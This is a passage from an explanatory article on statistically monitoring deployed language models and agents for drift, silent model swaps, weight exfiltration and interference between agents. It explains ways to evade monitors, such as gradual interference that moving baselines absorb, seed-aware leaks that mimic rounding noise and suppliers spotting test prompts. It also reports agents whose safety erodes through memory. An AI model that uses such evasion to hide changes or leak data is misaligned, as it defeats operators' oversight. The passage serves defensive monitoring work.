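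They also tested the approach on software that drafts clinical notes at a hospital, before and after a known update. The adaptive monitors detected the change faster than fixed ones. Answers to the questions they learned showed that doctors were deleting less unnecessary text and reorganising fewer notes, so the detected change was an improvement. Such a monitor follows a single stream of live data, so a change in the patients or the doctors can also set it off. Its false-alarm guarantee is exact only as the set of normal items grows without limit. Thirty items were enough in the experiments, but with that many, the estimated share of "yes" answers to a question is typically off by about 9 percentage points when the true share is 50 percent.

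### Rare prompts and local failures

An audit covers only the prompts that someone sends. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed for *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers the behaviour, 2,000 randomly chosen prompts have an 18 percent chance of including at least one that does. A single triggered response cannot double the bettor's wealth, so it would rarely cause an alarm.

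Averages can hide more common failures too. In *Who Drifted*, the answers on one of six topics became less helpful while the rest stayed the same. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the mild form of this change, even when the stronger judge scored 30 percent of the items. If the topics are equally common, a drop of 0.3 in one topic lowers the overall average by 0.05, which is the amount the monitor allows for possible calibration error.

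Separate monitors for each topic did detect the change. Dividing the false-alarm allowance among six topics raises the threshold from 50 to 300 coins, which requires only 1.8 more nats of evidence, but each monitor receives about a sixth of the data. Depending on the topic and the rating criterion, the monitors for assistant answers detected anywhere from none to all of the product changes. Operators also have to choose the groups in advance. If the answers get worse only for customers who write in Portuguese, and those customers ask about every topic, all six averages may fall too little to cause an alarm.

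## Can users detect that the model behind a commercial service was changed?

When an agent is built on a hosted language model, much of its policy runs on the supplier's computers. If the warehouse company's customer-service agent sends every question to a commercial model, the supplier, or an intruder who has broken into the supplier's servers, can change the agent's behaviour without touching the company's software. The company's earlier test results then come from a model it no longer uses. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that agents are especially exposed to such changes, because small differences in early steps can grow into large ones later in the task.

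Suppliers' documents rarely show whether a model was changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model now answering requests is the one in the company's safety evaluations. All nine offer dated or numbered model names, but many customers use an *alias*, a name that the supplier can point to a newer model. DeepSeek has pointed the alias "deepseek-chat" to several versions since May 2024. Only two of the nine publish a central list of which model each alias currently points to. Six have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outside testing.

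Customers can still test the service's answers. Audits that score behaviour check for one kind of change, such as more toxicity, while the tests below check for any change.

### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. If the developer has published the model's weights (its trained parameters), the reference can be a copy that the tester runs. For a closed model, the reference has to be the same service at an earlier date.

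Long answers almost never repeat exactly, so the test counts partial matches. It lines up two answers to the same prompt and computes the share of positions at which they agree. The averages of this similarity give the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD = similarity within the reference + similarity within the service − 2 × similarity between the two

Suppose two reference answers agree at 10 percent of positions on average, two answers from the service agree at 12 percent, and one answer from each agree at 9.5 percent. The MMD is 0.10 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.095 = 0.03. To obtain a p-value, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the MMD is at least as large. Random word choice and ordinary server noise do not cause extra false alarms if they are the same in both samples, because the shuffled groups contain them too.

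In simulations, the researchers asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia excerpts and collected about ten answers to each. They altered five models by watermarking their text or by *quantising* them (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory). At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4 percent. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

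They then audited 31 commercial *endpoints* (addresses at which a supplier serves a particular model) in the summer of 2024. Nine companies ran these endpoints, which between them served four of Meta's Llama models. The test flagged 11 endpoints, even though it accepted a match with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit original. One company's version of Llama 3 8B had an MMD of 0.03 from the original, about the same as that of a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but hourly audits would be expensive for a customer.

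### Tracking the log probabilities of one token

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. Some services report the logarithms of the highest few probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers because they carry much more information than the chosen token.

The numbers vary even when the model and the prompt stay the same. A server processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the rounding in its arithmetic. Successive requests may also reach different hardware. A check for exact equality would therefore raise constant false alarms. Log-probability tracking compares averages instead:

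1. The tester sends the single letter "x" several times, requests one token of output each time, and records the log probabilities, usually for the top 5 to 20 tokens.
2. The tester does the same later.
3. For each token that appears in either set, the program averages its log probability before (a) and after (b). If a response omits a token, the program fills in the lowest value that the response contains.
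4. The test statistic S is the average of |a − b| over all these tokens.

If the log probabilities of three tokens change from −0.50, −1.20 and −2.60 to −0.53, −1.10 and −2.65, then S = (0.03 + 0.10 + 0.05)/3 = 0.06. Shuffling the responses between the two periods and recalculating S shows whether 0.06 is more than server noise would produce. With ten responses in each period, there are 184,756 ways to split them.

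To compare methods, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding noise to them, in amounts from tiny to drastic. They applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and mixed the test prompts with random user requests to imitate a busy server. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling the altered versions from the original.

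| | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one response to each prompt per hour, so collecting the ten new responses for a full test takes ten hours. The lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap widely, but the costs differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

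Log-probability tracking could reliably detect the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while Model Equality Testing needed about half the weights to be removed. Log-probability tracking also often detected full fine-tuning on a single example. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, was harder for every method to detect. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA changed the weights about as much as one step of full fine-tuning.

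Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live endpoints from ten suppliers for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 hourly responses with the previous day's, which should cancel any daily cycle in server load. They flagged a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, and none occurred on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

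This rule is much less sensitive than the benchmark results suggest. A shift of 1.0 in log probability changes a probability by a factor of 2.7. A supplier that phased in a change over a week might also avoid an alarm, because each day would differ only slightly from the last. The rule also has no known false-alarm rate. The researchers asked four suppliers about early findings. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, although one of these, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

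The method also depends on the supplier's cooperation. Only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests.

### Finding prompts on which the model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that removes the need for log probabilities. B3IT uses only the first token of each answer, and it is sensitive to changes because it uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied.

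A model gives each token a score, and a setting called the *temperature*, T, controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. If two tokens lead the rest and their scores differ by g, the model picks the first with probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T))

Suppose the two tokens have equal scores and an update raises the first one's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50 to 50.25 percent. Each answer then provides about 0.0000125 nats of evidence, so it would take roughly 370,000 answers to make the data 100 times more probable under the change than without it. At a temperature of 0.001, the probability rises from 50 to more than 99.99 percent, and a few answers are enough.

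Ordinary prompts become less useful for detecting a change as the temperature falls. For a small shift Δ in the gap, the evidence per answer is proportional to p(1 − p)(Δ/T)². If the two tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at one quarter, so the evidence grows without limit as T approaches zero. Otherwise, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, so the model gives the same answer before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of tokens.

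Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding creates some, and server noise can tip a near-tie either way. B3IT therefore uses the noise that log-probability tracking has to average out:

1. The tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps five that produce more than one answer. The researchers call these *border inputs*.
2. The tester collects 50 reference answers to each.
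3. At each later check, the tester collects three new answers to each and computes the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies of each token.
4. The average distance over the five prompts is the test statistic.

If a prompt's reference answers are half A and half B, three new answers of A, A and B give a distance of 0.17, and three As give 0.5. An unchanged model will still give three identical answers to such a prompt a quarter of the time, so that result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. An unchanged model will do this on all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000.

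On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. At that cost, Model Equality Testing reached 0.61, even when the researchers ran it at temperature zero, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Log-probability tracking remained slightly better. (Its $0.14 a year pays for one answer an hour, while B3IT's $2.20 pays for a full check of 15.)

The researchers found border inputs on 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. One detected change matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog for January 29, 2026, when the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different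 model with 14 billion.

Border inputs for one model are rarely border inputs for another, so the tester may have to find new ones after a change. The method also fails if the service hides the model's reasoning, because the tester then can't see the first token.

### What an alarm establishes

If chance is an unlikely explanation, an alarm from any of these tests shows that the distribution of outputs changed, but not that the answers became worse or that anyone changed them deliberately.

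Leshin and colleagues' monitor sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and converts the answers to lists of numbers. It compares these with a baseline using the *energy distance*, which is like the MMD but uses distances instead of similarities. It then combines the p-values into accumulating evidence, as an e-process does. Because the comparisons share a baseline, the false-alarm guarantee is probably only approximate, as with WATCH's frozen comparison set. In December 2025 the monitor raised an alarm about an endpoint run by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

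Other alarms may also have innocent explanations. In one of the 37 suspected changes found by log-probability tracking, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the supplier had made a superficial change to how it converts tokens to text. Leshin and colleagues found that DeepInfra's version of the model Kimi K2 set off an alarm at nearly every check in November 2025. DeepInfra may have been updating the model constantly, or requests may have kept reaching different machines.

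The size of a change is only a rough guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared suppliers on programming problems, the MMD explained about 39 percent of the variation in their differences in accuracy. A customer who receives an alarm still has to rerun the tests relevant to the agent's job.

A lack of alarms proves even less. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which tested unofficial resellers, warns that passing Model Equality Testing shows equality only on the prompts used. A dishonest supplier could also recognise the test prompts, such as a lone "x" every hour, and send only those to the original model. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), Cai and colleagues compared several output-based tests in adversarial settings and concluded that software-only methods are unreliable against subtle substitutions.

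Comparing a service with its own past also misses a wrong model that was in use from the start, because the service will look stable. *KBF* (2026) rejects such comparisons for resellers because resellers change suppliers too often to provide a stable history.

Partial changes are also hard to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) examines a case where a supplier secretly sends 10 percent of requests to another model. With 200 queries, its test detected the switching between 33 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

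### How people noticed the changes to Claude and Grok

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain about worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three faults in the company's infrastructure:

- From August 5, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 percent of its requests at first. A routine change on August 29 raised the share, which peaked at 16 percent in the worst hour.
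- From August 25, a misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- In late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, which sometimes caused the most probable token to disappear from consideration.

All three faults were drift, in the sense that nobody intended to change Claude's answers. User reports led to their discovery. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In its account, Anthropic does not credit a statistical change test with detecting any of the faults. It said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its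 production systems.

An outside monitor might have missed the first fault too. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong servers at random, a B3IT check with 15 answers has only an 11 percent chance of including at least one affected answer. If 16 percent of requests are misrouted, the chance rises to 93 percent, but two or three affected answers among 15 would barely change the average distance.

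A similar episode in 2026 shows why monitoring the model alone is not enough. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming agent and related products in March and April. One reduced the default amount of reasoning, one repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and one told the agent to be brief. The API was unaffected, so testing the model through it would not have revealed the changes. Users again noticed the problem first. After their reports, a broader set of evaluations showed that the instruction to be brief had lowered performance by 3 percent on one evaluation.

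Even a good benchmark needs many tasks to detect a drop of that size. If success fell from 70 to 67 percent and each version attempted its own random sample of tasks, an ordinary two-sided test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would need about 3,800 tasks per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop.

The change to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was tampering. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports xAI's statement that someone made an unauthorised modification to Grok's instructions on the social network X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about subjects such as baseball and video games.

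Users noticed the change to Grok the same day. In an Associated Press report (Newsday, 2025), the computer scientist Jen Golbeck describes sending Grok a photograph from a dog show and receiving an answer about South Africa. She concluded that someone had written the response into the system, because a chatbot's answers normally vary and Grok's kept making nearly identical points. Model Equality Testing relies on the same clue, since unusually uniform answers raise the similarity within the service's sample.

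xAI's statement does not mention a statistical test. It promises a team on duty around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems do not catch. A daily set of unrelated questions to the chatbot on X would very probably have revealed the change, because it affected so many topics. A monitor of xAI's service for developers would probably have missed it, since the statement mentions only the instructions on X.

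xAI also began to publish those instructions so that the public could review every change. This does not prove which instructions are in use. When Grok produced antisemitic answers in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people. The software developer Simon Willison found that the line was missing from the history of the published prompts.

### Detecting the theft of a model's weights

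An intruder who controls a supplier's server may want to steal the model rather than change the opinions in its answers. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) consider a server that leaks data, such as the model's weights, by hiding it in answers that look ordinary. Their test is for the model's owner, who can replay each prompt on a trusted server with the same *random seed* (the number that fixes the model's random choices), which customers usually cannot do.

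Every token would match if both servers worked identically, but rounding differences caused at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 percent of normal responses, depending on the model. Most of these mismatches occur when the two leading tokens are nearly tied, so a mismatch is more suspicious when the gap between them is wide. For each of seven gap thresholds, the monitor records whether a response contains a mismatch with a gap at least that wide (x = 1) or not (x = 0). A separate bettor for each threshold places the same bet as before, 1 + λ(x − θ), but with the normal average θ replaced by q, a cautious upper limit on the share of normal responses with such a mismatch. The monitor raises an alarm when the average wealth of the seven bettors reaches 200 coins. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent, of which 0.5 percent comes from the betting and 0.5 percent from the risk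 that some q is too low.

The researchers estimated each q from 125 normal responses. An event that never happened in those 125 would still have a limit of 5.6 percent. At that limit, one occurrence can multiply a bettor's wealth by up to 9.4, and a response without the event can at most halve it.

The experiment covered four models, with the recorded responses resampled into 1,000 streams of 250 for each setting. When the intruder did not know the seed, the monitor raised an alarm in every attacked stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses, and in none of the normal streams. An earlier rule that judged each token separately missed this attack completely and raised a false alarm in nearly every normal stream. The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than 1,000 streams would suggest, because all the normal streams for a model reuse the same 250 responses.

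An intruder who knew the seed could make the deviations look more like rounding errors. Against such an intruder, the monitor detected between none and all of the streams within 250 responses on two of the models, and it detected faster leaks more easily. On the other two models, which had more mismatches in normal use, it never detected more than 1.7 percent. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that the leaks it missed may be too slow to steal a large model but could still carry small secrets.

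The guarantee depends on a calibration period in which the owner knows that the server is clean. If the theft has already begun, its mismatches raise the limits and count as normal. If the prompts, model, hardware or serving software change afterwards, the owner may need to calibrate again.

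## What should a monitor compare against when the agent is meant to keep changing?

When an agent keeps learning after deployment, its reference data goes out of date. Suppose the warehouse company gives its customer-service agent a memory of past conversations. Over a few months, the agent learns new return rules, new product names and which answers customers find helpful. Its answers now differ from the reference data, so an accurate change test raises an alarm, although the agent has done what the company wanted. New tools and further training have the same effect.

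Operators can't assume all learning is harmless, either. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compares agents' responses to requests for harmful code before and after they accumulate memories of earlier work, and reports that memory can weaken their safety training. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes one way this can happen without an attack, in which the agent stores interactions that received good feedback and retrieves similar ones to guide new decisions.

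Sometimes it is unclear whether a change is legitimate. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents whose memories of a user's personal preferences affect the settings they choose in professional tasks. Its tests strictly separate the personal from the professional so that errors can be measured, but according to the paper, the line between personalisation and drift is often fuzzy in real use.

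### Fixed and moving baselines

The Shewhart chart, a simple *control chart*, raises an alarm when a reading falls outside its limits, which are usually k standard deviations above and below the average of reference readings. If the readings are independent and follow a known bell curve, k = 3 gives about one false alarm in 370 readings.

A *fixed baseline* uses the same reference period for as long as the monitor runs. A *moving baseline* recalculates the average and standard deviation from the most recent readings, such as the last 200.

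Suppose the agent's answers average 80 words a day at launch, with a standard deviation of 5 between days, so limits of three standard deviations are 65 and 95 words. Over the next year the average rises gradually to 100 because the company offers more services. The fixed baseline now raises an alarm on about five days in six, making it useless for detecting anything new. The moving baseline has shifted its limits to roughly 85 and 115 and raises few alarms, but it would have shifted them the same way if an intruder had caused the increase. Recalibrating a robot's failure detector carries a similar risk.

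### Comparing agents at two points in time

Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a test for whether an agent in a group has changed between two dates. It needs only the agents' answers:

1. The tester asks every agent the same questions on both dates, several times each.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar answers. The program averages the lists for each question.
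3. The program measures how much the averages differ between agents and between dates. It then draws a map on which every agent has one point per date, and the distances between points match these differences as closely as possible.
4. The test statistic is the distance between an agent's two points. To see how large it could be by chance, the program shuffles that agent's answers between the dates and places the points again, many times.

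The researchers applied the test to 99 simulated members of the US Congress. Each was a copy of the same small language model, which received the real member's two most relevant tweets before answering a question. The model never changed, but the collection of tweets grew. For each of 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, the researchers used 100 questions on each of three topics and asked every question 25 times.

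The agents changed on all three topics, including candy and chocolate. Agents that keep retrieving new material will usually change, so the differences between topics were more informative than whether any change occurred. On public health, the largest changes clustered around the first two years of COVID-19. The rank correlation between the size of a change and its closeness to the middle of that period was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It was 0.34 for general politics and 0.01 for candy. With only 13 intervals between dates, the correlation would have a standard error of about 0.21 if there were no real relation. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the public-health result, but it could easily explain the gap between public health and general politics.

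In simulations with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the actual rate was between 5 and 10 percent. With 99 unchanged agents, that means about five to ten false alarms per comparison. Using separate answers to draw the map and to run the test brings the rate close to 5 percent but slightly reduces the test's power.

Bridgeford and Helm also describe a test for groups, such as all the Republicans. It compares the group's points on the two dates, then randomly swaps the dates for some agents to see how large a difference chance could produce. The test kept its false-alarm rate near 5 percent and needed far less computation because it doesn't redraw the map after each swap.

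Agents with memory need a different kind of test, one that first measures how fast an agent normally changes and then checks for unusual changes.

### A control chart for a group of agents

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the two-date method to continuous monitoring:

1. At every time step, the monitor asks all the agents a fixed set of questions.
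2. It embeds and averages the answers, then places every agent at every step on one map, as before.
3. For each pair of time steps, it measures how much the group's points differ as a whole.
4. A second map turns these differences into a single number per time step, φ. Steps at which the group behaved similarly have similar values of φ.
5. The average and standard deviation of φ over a reference window set the control limits.

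If φ has averaged 0.20 over the window, with a standard deviation of 0.02, limits set three standard deviations from the mean are 0.14 and 0.26. A value of 0.27 raises an alarm, but it doesn't show which agent changed or how.

The published version builds its maps from the complete record, including steps later than the one it is testing. A live monitor doesn't have those later steps, so it would have to build the maps from a reference period and place new steps on them. An agent that was already compromised during that period would distort all later readings.

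### Sudden and gradual interference in a simulation

Helm and colleagues tested the chart on five simulated agents that used the language model GPT-4o mini. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers. The correct answers to the other ten each had a 4 percent chance of changing at every step, like the answer to "What is the weather today?". Each agent started with some of the answers and learned the rest by asking the other agents.

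The agents did well only if they kept learning. When their memory never replaced an answer, their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20 percent, no better than guessing. Agents that favoured recent memories did much better.

When nobody interfered with the agents, a fixed baseline taken from steps 100 to 300 caused repeated false alarms because φ drifted below the lower limit as the agents learned. A moving baseline of 200 steps followed the drift, and φ stayed mostly within its limits.

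The researchers then made one agent give the others a planted phrase instead of real answers. When this interference started suddenly, several consecutive readings of φ fell outside the moving limits. When it started gradually, the limits moved with φ, which mostly stayed inside them. The other agents' accuracy fell sharply and then partly recovered after sudden interference, but it declined slowly and settled at a lower level after gradual interference.

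The experiment included 100 repetitions each with no interference, fast interference and slow interference, and tried limits of two, three and five standard deviations. Slow interference caused fewer alarms than fast interference at every limit. At five standard deviations, it was nearly indistinguishable from no interference. To save money, these runs replaced the language model with a simple program that looked up stored answers. In a direct comparison, the program's accuracy over time was almost identical to the model's.

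The repetitions tested only the moving baseline, so they don't show how well a fixed one would have detected gradual interference.

The problem also appeared in much larger simulated groups. In one setting with 100,000 agents, 100 compromised agents spread the planted phrase to 57 percent of the others, while the chart raised 35 percent fewer alarms than in matching runs without interference. In some other settings the chart raised more alarms than usual, but several of those comparisons are based on four alarms or fewer.

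### How a moving baseline absorbs a change

Suppose readings normally average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, then jump to an average of 3 and stay there. The table shows how far a typical new reading lies from the moving average as new data fill the window.

| Share of the window from after the change | Window average | Window standard deviation | Distance of a typical new reading, in window standard deviations |
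|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.35 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.80 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0 |

When half the window is new, its average has risen to 1.5, so a typical new reading is only 1.5 above it. Mixing old and new readings also raises the window's variance to 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 3² = 3.25 and its standard deviation to 1.80, so the distance is 1.5/1.80, or about 0.8. Helm and colleagues' approximation gives 1.5 because it leaves out the wider spread. With a fixed baseline, the distance would stay at 3.0.

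The wider spread restricts how far readings taken after a change can stand out, however large the change is. If these readings make up a share f of the window, a typical one lies at most √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations from the window's mean. At f = 10 percent, this maximum is 3. With a 200-step window and alarm limits of three standard deviations, a typical new reading therefore lies outside the limits for at most the first 20 steps after the change. An operator who looked at the chart later might see nothing wrong. It is safer to keep the alarm on until someone has investigated, and to stop updating the baseline in the meantime.

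A CUSUM based on the same moving baseline gathers evidence only while the change is entering the window. Helm and colleagues suggest running it alongside the control chart because it can add up deviations too small for the chart to flag.

### The trade-off between learning and security

Helm and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a moving baseline can miss interference that is gradual enough, even if the total effect is large. They also prove that a fixed baseline raises false alarms at nearly every step once legitimate learning has moved the average reading well beyond the limits. They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every adversary.

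The proof for the moving baseline assumes that, without interference, the readings are independent and their distribution never changes. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that neither their simulation nor real systems meet this condition, but they expect the result to extend to readings whose dependence fades over time. The proof also assumes that the average effect on φ is proportional to the expected number of false answers, up to a ceiling. They have not derived this second assumption from how agents learn. The theorem therefore shows that such interference is possible in their model, but not how often it would succeed in practice.

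Their summary of the trade-off also goes further than the proof, which covers the two failures but not the matching claims that a moving baseline tolerates learning and a fixed one detects interference. A moving baseline tolerates only gradual learning, because it separates fast changes from slow ones whether or not they are legitimate. If the company installs an approved new model overnight, the readings may jump and set off the same alarm as a sudden attack.

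Whether the conjecture holds probably depends on what the monitor can observe. If interference and learning lead to identical answers, no test on those answers can distinguish them, but a test that uses other information might. Prinster and colleagues' monitor WATCH, for example, can ignore harmless changes in a model's inputs.

WATCH can do this because it receives the true outcomes and its designers decided in advance which changes to tolerate. It doesn't disprove the conjecture, since the experiments included no adversary and an intruder who changed only the inputs might go unnoticed. But operators can likewise decide in advance what an agent may change.

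### Keeping a record of approved changes

If operators record every approved change, they can start a new fixed baseline after each one and investigate any unrecorded change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends a set of test questions grouped by risk. The operator runs each question several times, stores the results with the prompt and model versions, and reviews an update before adopting it if any group falls below its required standard. Xie points out that after a system's behaviour really changes, operators may have to suspend the old statistical guarantees and rebuild them from new data.

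Comparing each new version only with the previous one can let quality decline over successive updates. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies this problem, known in drug trials as *bio-creep*. Its example is diagnostic software judged by the share of sick patients it detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if it improves one measure and lowers the other by no more than 5 percentage points.

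In one simulation, each update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Every update was acceptable compared with the version just before it, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. If the software starts at 90 percent on both measures and the operator approves 20 such updates, it ends at 77.5 percent on both.

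This decline occurred repeatedly when testing against only the latest approved version, but testing against all previously approved versions kept it under control. The tests run from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure, so having many earlier versions doesn't require a stricter threshold for each test.

Comparing updates only with the first version also worked badly. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for a while, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. This policy approved versions that were worse than the current one because they still beat the original.

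Feng and colleagues' guarantees assume that the patients and the data source stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that these guarantees can fail when the data change over time, which is likely in a long deployment.

A record of approved changes also suits separate updates better than continuous learning, because an agent that learns from every conversation may change thousands of times a month. The company could collect new memories in a separate store, test the agent with them weekly, and add them only if the agent passes. This would slow the agent's learning, and someone would still have to decide which changes are acceptable.

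### Several baselines of different ages

A monitor can compare current data with last week, last month and the launch period at the same time. Suppose the customer-service agent refuses 10 percent of refund requests at launch, and the share rises by half a percentage point each month. After one month the share is 10.5 percent, and it would take about 34,000 requests for the data to become 100 times more probable under the new rate than under the old one. After a year the share is 16 percent, and a comparison with the launch period needs only about 270 requests to reach the same ratio.

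Extra baselines add little delay, because sharing one false-alarm limit among three e-processes requires only 1.1 more nats of evidence from each.

Comparing the agent against its launch baseline will also trigger alarms about legitimate learning. The rise to 16 percent, for example, might come from a new refund policy. Operators could therefore treat these alarms as a reason to review the agent, and save emergency measures for sudden changes.

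Another option is to delay each baseline update until the process appears normal. *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning* (Capizzi and Masarotto, 2020) proposes this for factory control charts, and *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning* (Huberts, Goedhart and Does, 2022) examines how it works. The chart measures how many standard deviations each reading since the last update lies from the baseline average, then squares these distances and adds them up. After d readings, it updates the baseline if the total is below 1.5d − 50.

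With an accurate baseline and no change, each squared deviation averages 1, so the first update comes after about 100 readings. If the process has shifted by half a standard deviation, the average rises to 1.25 and the first update comes after about 200. A Shewhart chart with an average run length of 500 also needs about 202 readings to detect this shift, so it may include shifted readings in its baseline before it raises an alarm. In simulations with an average run length of 370, this happened to more than 60 percent of charts.

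Updating the baseline sometimes improved detection even when some of the added readings had shifted, presumably because the original baseline of 50 readings was inaccurate. Zago and Capizzi (2023), in *Alternative parameter learning schemes for monitoring process stability*, make updates less likely when the evidence points to a change. In their simulations, this detected small, early shifts better than constant updating did, and larger or later shifts about as well.

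These methods were developed for processes with one stable normal state, where updates only make the estimate of that state more accurate. A learning agent has no such state. If its legitimate learning looks like a fault, a cautious monitor will stop updating and act like one with a fixed baseline.

### Questions whose answers should stay the same

Operators can also use different baselines for different questions. The customer-service agent's answer to "When does the warehouse close?" may change, and the operator can check it against the company's current records. The agent should always refuse to answer "Can you give me another customer's address?", so a fixed baseline for that question never goes out of date.

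Helm and colleagues' simulation already contains such a division, but φ combines all 50 questions. Without interference, the agents learned to answer the 40 permanent questions almost perfectly. A fixed baseline for accuracy on those questions would probably have avoided most of the false alarms caused by the other ten, and might have revealed the gradual decline, but the researchers did not test this. Such a baseline would miss interference that affected only the answers that are allowed to change.

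Asking questions can alter an agent that remembers conversations. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by copying the agent's conversation state, asking the copy one question and then discarding the copy. One of its 25 questions is "What's your favorite programming language?" In a new chat, a model typically replies that it has no preferences, but after a long programming session it may name Python.

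Ding and colleagues compared real sessions with meaningless text of the same length to separate the effect of a session's content from that of its length. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual manner of an assistant. On one long programming session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real content than after the meaningless text. Ding and colleagues also followed models through 57 real sessions and found that the change often appeared early and then persisted.

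A new chat is a poor baseline for an agent in the middle of a long task. Text from unrelated real sessions lowered the scores by a similar amount, so ordinary work is enough to cause the change. Trusted sessions at a similar stage would be a better baseline.

The change in manner was also a poor indicator of harm. When the models continued the same programming task, the real session made their tool use more accurate, which Ding and colleagues attribute to useful information in the session. In chats without tools, the same session made some models ignore formatting instructions and write much longer answers.

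## Which changes can no such test detect?

Better questions and baselines help a monitor use its data well, but no test can find evidence that the data do not contain. KL divergence measures how much evidence they contain, so it limits what any test can detect.

### The limit on evidence

Let P be the distribution of everything a monitor records when nothing is wrong, and Q the distribution after a change. The monitor raises a false alarm with probability α and misses the change with probability β. However elaborate its calculations, they end in either an alarm or no alarm. An alarm has probability α under P and 1 − β under Q, so the KL divergence between the two sets of outcomes is:

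d(α, β) = α ln[α/(1 − β)] + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/β]

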